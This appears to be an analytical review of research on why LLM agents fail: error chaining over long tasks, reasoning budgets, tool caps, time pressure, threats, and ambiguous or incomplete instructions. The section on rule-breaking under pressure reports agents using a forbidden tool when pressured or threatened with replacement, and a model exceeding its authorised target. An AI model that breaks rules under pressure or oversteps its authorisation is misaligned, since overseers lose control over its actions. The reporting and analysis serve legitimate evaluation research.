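By this measure, the strongest models melted down most often. On the longest tasks, DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 had the two highest scores, yet they melted down in 19% and 13% of runs. The study attributes this to strong models trying ambitious strategies that sometimes become unmanageable. A simpler explanation is that the measure partly detects ordinary varied work. The measure also misses agents that call one tool over and over, because their calls have no variety, even though the study's definition of a meltdown includes looping. The study has not yet checked the measure against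 a full set of hand-labelled runs.

The second scaffold let agents write notes, which it then included in every later prompt. If agents fail long tasks mainly because they forget things, notes should help. On the two longest classes of task, no model's score improved and six models' scores fell, with Kimi K2.5 losing the most (0.14 points). Writing notes takes steps and rereading them takes tokens, so the notes may have caused more runs to hit the scaffold's limits. The experiment therefore shows only that this kind of memory did not help within those limits.

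### Errors after errors

Testing whether one error leads to another requires examining individual steps. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs of agents doing software repair, terminal tasks (which they call computer use) and data analysis in biology. They counted a step as an error only if the agent committed to a decision that was wrong given the evidence it had and that led away from a solution, so merely reading a file did not count.

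In software repair, agents got a step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. On terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. On Swain and Guttmann's scale for human operators, the dependence between errors is between moderate and high for software repair and slightly above high for terminal tasks.

These figures also give the share of wrong steps in a long run. Call this share q. A wrong step follows either another wrong step or a correct one, so for software:

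q = 0.404q + 0.030(1 − q)

The solution is 0.030 / 0.626, or about 4.8% of steps. The software runs averaged 28 steps. An agent that starts correctly and faces the 3.0% risk of error at each step has a 0.97^28, or 43%, chance of completing 28 steps without an error. If errors were independent and 4.8% of steps were wrong, the chance would be 0.952^28, or 25%. Clustering therefore leaves many more runs without errors, but runs with at least one error average 2.3 errors instead of 1.8.

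An agent with a 3.0% error rate at every step, whatever happened before, would also complete 43% of 28-step runs without an error. The results match because dependence on earlier errors can only affect the steps after the first error.

*Beyond pass@1* nevertheless claims that correlated errors make task failure "exponentially worse" than independent ones. A two-step task shows the mistake. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, both steps are correct 81% of the time. If the second step is wrong exactly when the first is, both are correct 90% of the time, but the study's formula for correlated errors gives at most 75%. The formula is based on the correct observation that correlation makes the number of errors vary more from run to run. But at the same average error rate, greater variation means more runs with many errors and, in cases like this one,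 more runs with none.

Rahman and colleagues found 588 runs that failed without a single decisive mistake and 343 that succeeded despite one. Correlated errors could therefore still reduce the success rate by making recovery harder. The size of that effect depends on how often agents recover, and it need not grow exponentially with task length.

### Does one error cause the next?

Wrong steps may follow each other because an error misleads the agent, or because some runs are difficult from start to finish. Differences in difficulty between runs can produce the same step error rates even if no step affects another. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of being wrong in 92% of software runs and a 50% chance in the other 8%. Steps would then be wrong 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 41% of the time after a wrong one, almost exactly what Rahman and colleagues observed.

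If the explanation is a mix of easy and hard runs, 69% of 28-step software runs would have no errors, compared with 43% if all runs were alike and each step depended only on the one before. The table compares the two explanations' predictions for runs of average length with the shares in Rahman and colleagues' data.

| Runs without errors | Software (28 steps) | Terminal (33 steps) |
|---|---|---|
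| If errors were independent | 25% | 2% |
| If each step depended only on the previous one | 43% | 17% |
| Observed | 54% | 55% |

In both kinds of work, more runs were error-free than dependence on the previous step can explain. Part of the gap arises because runs vary in length and short runs are more often error-free. The rest probably reflects differences between tasks and between models. For software, the observed share of error-free runs lies between the predictions of the two explanations, so both may contribute.

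Researchers can separate the explanations by planting errors. They replace a correct earlier step in an ongoing run with a wrong one, then measure how often the agent makes further errors on the same task. Any increase must come from the planted error, because the task's difficulty has not changed. Zhao recommends combining planted errors with repeated runs, and cites *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, by Sinha and colleagues, among the controlled experiments that address such questions directly. Rahman and colleagues only observed naturally occurring errors, so their ratios of about 14 for software tasks and 11 for terminal tasks are not estimates of how much harm one error causes.

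Individual runs do show how one error can cause others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for Alex to reply. No later step was difficult in itself, but the agent kept acting on the false belief that it had asked the right person.

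In the same study, a language model analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The analysis covered only failed runs, so it doesn't measure how often agents notice such evidence and recover.

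Errors can also make a run longer. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task that needs 20 operations into a run of 80. Long runs would then contain more errors than short ones even if length did not cause errors, so the number of steps an agent actually takes is no better a measure of length than the time a human takes.

### Recovery and feedback

After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 72% of software runs but only 19% of terminal runs. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. In software repair, a failing test reveals a mistake and a passing test confirms the correction. Terminal tasks seldom have such clear checks, so an agent may know that something is wrong but not whether it has fixed it.

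Within each kind of work, agents that noticed their first mistake recovered about as often as agents that did not, with a difference of no more than two percentage points. Pooling the two kinds of work would misleadingly make noticing a mistake appear to reduce the chance of recovery. This is because the terminal agents noticed most of their first mistakes but rarely recovered, whereas the software agents overlooked 76% of theirs in their written reasoning and still usually solved the task.

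Feedback is a plausible explanation, but Rahman and colleagues did not vary it. Terminal tasks differ from software repair in many other ways, and recovery may be harder in them. Researchers could check the effect of feedback directly by giving agents the same software tasks with and without access to the tests. Rahman and colleagues describe their recovery results as preliminary.

If feedback does have this effect, the same step error rate can lead to very different run failure rates. Suppose that 57% of 28-step runs contain an error, as in the calculation for software, and that only runs with errors can fail. Then 16% of runs would fail with a 72% recovery rate, compared with 46% with a 19% recovery rate. Improving recovery could reduce failures considerably without making any step more reliable.

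### Lengthening the same kind of task

A controlled test of task length should add steps without otherwise changing the work. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* for web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They either inserted necessary steps into a task, such as extra permission checks, or joined several independent tasks into one. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet, running each set of tasks three times.

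The success rate stayed fairly level or declined slowly over the first few additions, then dropped sharply. The drop came early for web tasks and later for operating systems and databases, while the robot tasks became much harder after even small additions. If the hazard were constant and the additions equal in size, the first addition would lower the success rate by the most percentage points, and each later one would lower it by fewer. The observed pattern therefore suggests that later additions carry a higher risk of failure than earlier ones.

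This is the best evidence here that longer tasks can fail more often than their number of steps predicts, but it is not conclusive. Each added task could require several actions, and the number could vary. Combining tasks also created extra work, because the agent had to switch between goals and check that one task had not disturbed another. Each longer set kept all the tasks from the shorter set and added new ones, so the mix of tasks changed with the length.

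Zhao proposes stopping the same task at several points and scoring repeated runs at each. For example, an agent might have to pass 5, 10 and 20 successive checkpoints of one programming job. This would show how the hazard changes as the agent progresses, without comparing short tasks with different and possibly harder long ones. But later checkpoints might involve harder work, and the context would grow. To isolate the effect of length, the researcher would also have to repeat steps of equal difficulty and vary the amount of earlier text separately.

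## Do time limits and pressure make agents err more?

Time limits make agents err more when they cut off necessary work, and otherwise do little harm. Threats, rewards and rudeness change only the wording of the prompt and have had little average effect on accuracy. Pressure may make agents more likely to break rules, but the best-known experiment does not separate the effect of pressure from that of repetition.

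A person under time pressure has less time and also feels rushed. For an agent, these are separate conditions. A developer can limit the tokens a model generates before it answers, cap its tool calls, or place it in an environment that keeps changing while it reasons. Each of these reduces the time or resources available to the agent. A developer can also write in the prompt that time is short. This leaves the agent's time and resources unchanged, so it can affect errors only if the model responds to the text, for example by reasoning less.

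### Reasoning budgets

Current models generate reasoning text before they answer, and developers can ask for more or less of it. More reasoning usually helps. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found that larger reasoning budgets improved models' results on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason longer. In one task, they mentioned an apple and an orange, included up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. The reasoning often reached the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers. In another task, Opus 4 predicted students'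 grades from their habits. With more reasoning, its predictions depended less on study hours, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Adding examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this.

These failures depend on the model and the task. When the irrelevant text was computer code, OpenAI's o3 became more accurate with a larger budget, while Opus 4 became less accurate. On standard arithmetic tests, models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. Training can also reverse the effect. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model for answering questions about sound. Its accuracy fell sharply when it reasoned for longer, but after training that rewarded good reasoning, longer reasoning raised its accuracy, up to a point.

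SPAR-H multiplies the error probability by a factor below 1 when operators have extra time. For a model given a larger reasoning budget, this multiplier would have to be below 1 for some tasks and above 1 for others, so it could not be constant on any scale.

The effect of longer reasoning also depends on whether the researcher or the model sets its length. Gema and colleagues let models reason freely, sampled five answers to each question and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. It showed no such fall when the researchers requested different reasoning budgets. They conclude that models are more prone to overthinking when they set the length themselves, but a model may also reason for longer because it is already stuck, so the length may not be what causes the errors.

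Hägele and colleagues found a similar difference in how consistent the errors are. They divided a model's total error into a part that repeats across attempts and a part that varies. The varying share is 0 if the model chooses the same wrong option every time and closer to 1 if its answers scatter. For the same question, this share was much higher among answers with longer-than-usual reasoning, although accuracy was about the same. Requesting a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered the share for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. A link between long reasoning and erratic failures in log files is therefore not a good reason to cut the budget.

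### Caps on tool calls

A tighter cap on tool calls can have little effect on accuracy. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a Gemini 2.5 Pro web search agent on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find. The agent answered 12.6% of the questions correctly when limited to 100 calls to each tool, and 10.3% when limited to 10. The tighter cap multiplied the error rate by 1.03 and the odds of an error by 1.26, but the difference is not much larger than the variation between repeated tests.

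The looser cap helped so little because the agent used few of the calls it allowed. The agent averaged about 14 searches per question, and often stopped because it had settled on an answer or was stuck. Liu and colleagues then added a message after each tool result with the number of calls used and remaining. With this message and a cap of 10, the agent answered 12.8% of questions correctly, about as many as with a cap of 100 and no message. With a cap of 100, the message improved accuracy by 1 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. Part of the gain may come from the advice on tool use that accompanied the first message.

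When a step cap stops runs that would have succeeded, no fixed error multiplier can describe its effect. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of its runs on one set of tasks, and half of the successful runs need more than 25 steps. A cap of 25 steps reduces the success rate to 45%, so the error rate rises from 10% to 55%, or 5.5 times. On a harder set, the agent succeeds in 70% of its runs, and half of those also need more than 25 steps. The same cap raises the error rate from 30% to 65%, or about 2.2 times. The odds of an error also rise by different factors, 11 and 4.3. The cap halves the success rate in both cases, but only because the share of successful runs that need more than 25 steps is the same. To predict the effect of a cap, a developer needs to know how many steps the agent's successful runs take.

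### A clock that keeps running

In most benchmarks, nothing changes while the model reasons. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built three video games that advance after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the agent has moved. One agent used DeepSeek R1 to reason at length and plan several moves. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 when the game advanced every 32,000 tokens to 0.05 when it advanced every 4,000. In Snake, for example, the agent hit a wall because it had planned its route from a position the snake had already left.

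A second agent used DeepSeek V3, which answers without long reasoning. It scored about the same at every speed, but its score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones. When forced to stop reasoning in time, R1 scored only 0.01, compared with 0.39 for V3, because the interrupted reasoning usually ended without a move. Running both models in parallel worked better, with a score of 0.58 at the fastest speed. Wen and colleagues varied the speed only at medium difficulty and the difficulty only at one speed, so they did not test how speed and difficulty combine.

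Training changes the effect of time pressure even more than the agent's design does. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained copies of the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on Snake and Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road. One copy, trained on games that waited for its moves, lost at least 97% of its low-speed reward when tested at high speed. Another copy trained on games that gradually sped up, and it received each new game state while it was still reasoning. It lost 18% on the kinds of task it had trained on and 31% on new ones. On the familiar Snake tasks at the fastest speed, the first copy scored 0.02 and the second scored 0.85. No single multiplier for time pressure could apply to both, although the underlying model, the game and the speed were the same.

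THERP's tables for human error include an interaction between stress and experience. In Schneider and colleagues' games, the corresponding interaction between time pressure and training accounts for most of the result.

Models also differ in how much time they need. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. On a typical task, a 50-minute limit would be more than enough for GPT-6 Astra but too short for GPT-5.6 Sol.

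### Knowing how much time is left

An agent can fail even when it has enough time, because it does not keep track of how much is left. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.1-chat agents negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. The clock included simulated speaking time at 150 words per minute. The agents reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they learned the limit only at the start, and in 32% when each message also came with the number of seconds left.

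The agents that failed had enough time to reach a deal. They exchanged 6.7 messages on average, and when the researchers replaced the clock with a limit of five messages, the same model reached a deal 99% of the time. Agents that saw a countdown made offers of about the same value as the others did, but accepted offers far more often. A note without a number, telling agents at every turn that the deadline was approaching, worked even better than the countdown.

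Because the time limits were the same in each comparison, the differences come from the text alone. But the same text did not help every model. In a later series, the researchers told some agents to work out the remaining time for themselves before each move. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Model | Limit stated once | Told to track time | Shown time left |
|---|---|---|---|
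| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.1-chat | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

The benefit of the countdown also depends heavily on the deadline. Sehgal and colleagues repeated the GPT-5.1-chat experiment without the speaking time, which made much shorter limits workable. The countdown raised the share of deals from 1% to 84% with a 30-second limit and from 83% to 96% with a 60-second limit. With limits of 120 seconds or more, agents nearly always reached a deal with or without it. The countdown therefore divided the odds of failure by about 520 at 30 seconds and by about 5 at 60 seconds. The larger figure is imprecise because only one deal was reached at 30 seconds without the countdown, but no plausible error would bring it near 5.

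Agents are also poor at judging what the passage of time implies. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, wrote conversations in which a user returns to an earlier question after a short or long gap. The agent has to decide whether to look up the information again, which makes sense for a share price after an hour but not for a published specification. Human annotators decided which choice was right. Without timestamps, models did about as well as guessing, because the text contained no sign of how long the gap was. With timestamps, no model scored above 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

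The human factor of available time therefore applies to agents only in part. SPAR-H sets the error probability to 1 when there is too little time to do the task, and the planning agent's score of 0.05 in the fast games is close to certain failure. Between too little time and plenty, the effect depends on how the agent works and on whether anything in its context shows the time left. An operator in a control room can look at a clock, so there is little reason for the human methods to treat access to the time left as a separate condition.

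### Threats and rewards

Prompts that threaten a model or promise it something are an obvious counterpart to human stress and motivation. In *Prompting Science Report 3*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested such prompts on 198 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions. According to Search Engine Journal, the prompts included threats to punch the model or report it to human resources, and offers of a thousand-dollar or trillion-dollar tip. The prompts had no effect on overall benchmark performance. They sometimes changed accuracy on individual questions dramatically, but the researchers found no reliable way to predict which questions would benefit.

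Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* describes a smaller Penn State experiment in which GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions more accurately as the prompts grew ruder. The test had only 50 questions, so a single changed answer moves the score by 2 percentage points.

Neither study supports a multiplier for threats like SPAR-H's multiplier of 2 for high stress. Stress can harm people's work through its physical effects and by distracting them, whereas a threat only adds a few words to a model's context. But both studies used exam questions with one right answer, and an agent on a long task can respond to pressure in other ways.

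### Rule-breaking under pressure

One such response is to take a forbidden shortcut. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave agents a task and two tools that could supposedly complete it. The instructions permitted one tool and prohibited the other, with a warning about the harm it would cause. The permitted tool always returned an error. The agent then received up to 12 messages that increased the pressure, for example with a closer deadline, a larger financial loss or a threat to replace the agent. The deadlines existed only in the text.

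Across 12 models, agents used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% with pressure. Misunderstanding the rule does not explain the increase, because the models correctly identified the tool as forbidden more than 99% of the time when the researchers asked whether it was allowed.

The comparison overstates the effect of pressure, because the agents under pressure also had more chances to break the rule. The figure without pressure covers one round of up to 12 turns, while the figure with pressure counts any use of the tool in up to 13 such rounds. If an agent has a 4.7% chance of using the tool in each round, and the rounds are independent, it will use the tool at least once in 47% of 13-round scenarios (1 − 0.953^13). The table applies this calculation to four models.

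| Model | No pressure, one round | Expected from 13 rounds without pressure | Observed with pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 25% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 38% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 47% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 39% | 77.8% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash is the only one of the 12 models that broke the rule more often than this calculation predicts. The predictions are too high because an agent that resists in one round is probably in a scenario that tempts it less. Pressure may therefore have affected other models too. Even Gemini's result could be due to the growing record of failed tool calls rather than the messages. A fairer test would give a second group of agents the same 13 rounds with neutral messages.

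Whatever the cause, the models responded very differently. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash started from almost the same rate, but Claude Sonnet 4 ended at 12.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 77.8%, so no single multiplier fits both on any scale. When the researchers gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warning, o4-mini's rate under pressure also rose, from 15.8% to 59.3%.

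Pressure may therefore increase rule-breaking more than it increases mistakes, but this comparison draws on studies with different models and tasks. Testing it would require counting both in the same runs. Newer models may also behave differently when a task is impossible within the rules. In OpenAI's own test of difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

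## How do ambiguous or incomplete instructions affect agents?

Unclear instructions can cut an agent's success rate by more than half. The drop depends on whether the agent can ask what the user meant, and partly on which meaning the researchers counted as correct.

An instruction can be unclear in four ways:

- It has several readings. "Delete the old reports" could mean last year's reports or the drafts that a final version has replaced.
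- It lacks a fact. "Send the contract to the new supplier" is impossible to carry out if no file contains the supplier's address.
- It conflicts with another instruction. A company's standing rules forbid refunds above $100, and a manager asks the agent to refund $150.
- The user reveals it piece by piece. Someone asks for a restaurant in New York and mentions two messages later that they are vegan.

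Whether a request is ambiguous depends on its context as well as its wording. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified only if the request and the available context together fail to determine the actions the user intended. For example, "Delete the old reports" is clear enough if one folder is named "old reports". Rewording a request without changing its meaning is a separate operating condition from underspecification.

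### Instructions revealed in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it will take him to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds one fact per message. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably give three hours instead of the correct five.

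Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, running each instruction ten times in each format, with a language model playing the user. Scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction came in pieces over several messages. When the user sent the same pieces as a list in a single message, models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The scoring favoured the split conversations, because it counted the best answer a model gave at any point.

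The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers.

| Task | Whole instruction | In pieces | Odds of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 90.2% | 64.3% | × 5 |
| Programming | 97.4% | 68.1% | × 18 |
| Database queries | 97.3% | 43.8% | × 46 |
| Tool calls | 97.8% | 36.3% | × 78 |

The model and the way of splitting the instructions are the same in every row, yet the multiplier differs by a factor of 15.

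Laban and colleagues divided the loss into lower ability and greater unreliability. They measured ability as a model's 90th-percentile score over repeated runs of the same instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability fell by about 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%.

For right-or-wrong tasks, the division between ability and unreliability is less informative than it looks. If a model's chance of solving a problem falls from 95% to 50%, its 90th-percentile score stays at 100 while its 10th-percentile score falls from about 100 to 0. The two measures would show unchanged ability and much greater unreliability, even though only the success rate changed. The result does show that splitting an instruction rarely makes a problem impossible, since a model that fails in one conversation often succeeds in another with the same facts.

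Much of the loss in reliability appears once an instruction is split across two messages. In a test of 31 instructions, the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs widened from 19 points when each instruction came in one message to 49 points with two messages and 71 with eight.

### Early guesses

The main explanation is that models answer too soon. A model that lacks a fact makes an assumption and produces a full solution. That solution stays in the context, and the model tends to patch it when new facts arrive instead of starting again. In the programming and database conversations, each attempt was on average longer than the one before.

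In programming and arithmetic, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model gave its first full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth. This comparison only suggests that answering early lowers scores, because nobody controlled when the models answered, and some problems that invite early answers may also be harder.

A better test has the user restate all the instructions in a final message. This raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%, but the model scored 90.9% when given the same list with no conversation before it. Both final messages were complete, so the remaining gap must come from the earlier exchange. Length is an unlikely cause, since these conversations typically fit within 8,000 tokens.

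Training can remove much of the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to wait for the whole instruction before answering. Its accuracy on split instructions rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. The training also taught the model to answer the last message as it would have answered the whole instruction, so waiting may not account for all of the gain. Warning models that the user might reveal the task over several messages improved scores by only about 1%.

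Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that guessing early is rational. Training rewards models for being helpful, and a provisional answer often helps more than a string of questions. A real user would also correct a wrong guess, which the simulated user seldom did. Liu and colleagues also attribute the loss in performance to missing information that no better model could supply. That cannot be right for these experiments, because the user has supplied all the information by the last message.

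### Newer models and changed requests

Models released since the original experiment still perform worse when instructions are split. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on GPT-5 and later models and found an average loss of 33%, compared with 39% in the original experiment. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In Liu and colleagues' version of the test, GPT-5.2 averaged about 91% on four tasks with whole instructions and 48.5% with split ones.

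*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) distinguishes three things users do during a conversation: add a detail, change a detail, or move on to a related task. Each conversation ended with the same request as the original benchmark, so the original tests could be used for scoring. The table shows GPT-5.5's success rates when each kind of change occurred twice.

| Conversation | Arithmetic | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
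|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Details added | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Details changed | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Task changed | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All three | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

The software column covers only 50 tasks and the database and search columns 100 each, so differences of a few points could be chance. Still, adding details late did little harm in arithmetic and a lot in search, while changing the task did a lot of harm in arithmetic and little in search. Only two details arrived late here, so the small arithmetic loss does not prove that GPT-5.5 would handle Laban's finer splits equally well. None of these tests included GPT-6 Astra.

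GPT-5.1's score on software repair fell from 72% to 0% when the request changed in all three ways. The model often used all 100 tool calls allowed per message, mostly to search the code, so both this limit and the changing request contributed to the zero score.

When a user changes a detail of a request, the new instruction conflicts with the old one and replaces it, but the old one can still affect the result. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that the average task score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as conversations contained more withdrawn and replaced information. Supplying the correct final request recovered only part of the loss. Tack and colleagues also found only a partial recovery with GPT-5.5 on database queries. After two changes of task, restating the full current request in every message raised its success rate from 65% to 75%, compared with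 80% when it received a single instruction.

This is evidence against Liu and colleagues' assumption that a model that knows what the user wants performs as well as if the conversation had never happened. It also suggests that clearing old instructions from the context could help more than repeating the new ones. These experiments do not cover conflicts like the refund example, where the agent has to decide whose instruction has priority.

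### Missing details and the option to ask

Agents can often guess what an instruction leaves out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models met 41.1% of unstated requirements by default. But prompts that left requirements out were twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or prompt, so a harmless omission may become a problem after an update. Stating every requirement did not reliably help, partly because models struggle to follow many requirements at once.

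Unlike guessing, asking a question removes the ambiguity in a request if the answer is clear, and sometimes a single question is enough. An agent can't remove a tight deadline in the same way.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how incomplete instructions affect agents on 500 software problems. Agents received the full description, a vague summary, or the summary along with a simulated user who knew the full description. With the summary alone, agents did not ask questions unprompted. When the researchers required them to ask, every model solved significantly more problems than with the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which the full description did not necessarily include, so the comparison slightly overstates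 the benefit of asking.

Deciding when to ask is harder for models. When the researchers encouraged questions without requiring them, only two of the six models were good at telling vague descriptions from complete ones. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, report a similar problem in question answering. Models prompted to ask either asked every time or asked questions too vague to obtain the missing fact.

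*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deleted information from longer tasks and gave agents a tool for asking the user questions. It counted a task as solved if at least one of three runs succeeded. The table shows how often agents asked and how many tasks they solved.

| Model | Tasks | Runs with a question | Solved without asking | Solved with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Tool use | 97% | 42% | 74% |
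| Gemini 3 Flash | Tool use | 50% | 44% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Software repair | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Software repair | 11% | 79% | 79% |

GPT-5.2's success rate on the tool-use tasks fell from 100% with complete instructions to 42% with incomplete ones. Pu and colleagues chose tasks that the model had already solved, and filled half of the tool-use set with versions on which agents had failed every time. The size of the drop depends on this selection, so it doesn't estimate the effect of missing information in general. The gain from asking is more informative because both results come from the same set of incomplete tasks.

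Questions also take up the user's time. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to help or that the user was a busy executive. Over 300 runs, it asked the waiting user 266 questions, which raised its score for partial progress by 25.6 points, and asked the busy executive 124, which raised it by 16.7 points. The gain was about 0.13 points per question with the busy executive, and about 0.06 points for each of the 142 additional questions with the waiting user.

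Whether an agent should ask a clarifying question depends on how much the answer would improve its chance of success and how bad a failure would be. If a failed run wastes 30 minutes of the user's time and answering a question takes 2, asking saves time on average only if it raises the chance of success by more than about 7 percentage points. An agent that asks about everything can therefore be the least useful even if it has the lowest error rate, because answering its questions can take more time than they save.

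### Ambiguous and missing information compared

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of ambiguous and missing information on the same tasks. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks and ran them on five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four scaffolds, for 20,160 runs in total. A run succeeded only if the agent completed the intended task and followed its rules, such as limits on which data it could open.

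| Instruction | Task completed | Rules kept | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous rules | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information in all three areas. But nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask was scored as not completing the task. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answering by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete instruction. With this adjustment, success with a missing goal rises to 36.6%, above the 31.6% for an ambiguous goal. One possible reason, according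 to Pu and colleagues, is that a vague phrase such as "the file" often leads agents to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas a gap is easier to notice.

The estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that an agent that learns the facts late does as well as one that had them from the start. The experiments with split instructions suggest that agents do worse when they learn the facts late.

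The scaffold affected how often agents asked for clarification more than the model did. In the NullClaw scaffold, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with unclear instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. A multiplier for unclear instructions measured in one scaffold could therefore be wrong in another, even for the same model.

### What counts as an error

For the last row of its table, *AM-Bench* deleted the rules from the agents' instructions but still used them for scoring. Agents completed the task as often as with complete instructions, but none of their runs counted as successful, and the odds of breaking a rule rose about 1,500-fold. An agent that opens a forbidden file has not become more careless if nobody told it to avoid that file.

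Instructions with two readings cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent chooses reading A in 70% of runs and reading B in the rest, and carries out whichever it chose with a 5% error rate. Its measured error rate then depends on the grader:

- If only A counts as correct, the agent fails in 1 − 0.7 × 0.95 = 33.5% of runs.
- If only B counts, it fails in 1 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 71.5%.
- If either counts, it fails in 5%.

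Compared with a clear instruction, the ambiguous one multiplies the error rate by 6.7, 14.3 or 1, although the agent behaves identically in all three cases. The multipliers differ because the ambiguity changes what counts as correct without changing how often the agent slips.

One way to judge an agent's choice is by what the user meant. By that standard, an agent that did B when the user meant A failed, however reasonable its choice. This works well for split instructions, where the user eventually states every requirement, and for the inbox experiment, where the user had stated the restriction. It works less well when the user has no settled intention. Someone who asks for "a short summary" may be equally happy with 100 words or 200.

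Deleting information from an instruction can also create a different task. In an example from Pu and colleagues, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes a clear request for all users once the age range is removed, but a correct answer to that request would fail the original test. They used a language model to find and remove such cases, which made up 18 of 233 candidates in one of their three sets.

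Even with the user's meaning as the standard, a fixed multiplier does not fit. Let a be the chance that the agent picks the meaning the user had in mind, and e its error rate once it has done so. Then:

P = (1 − a) + a × e

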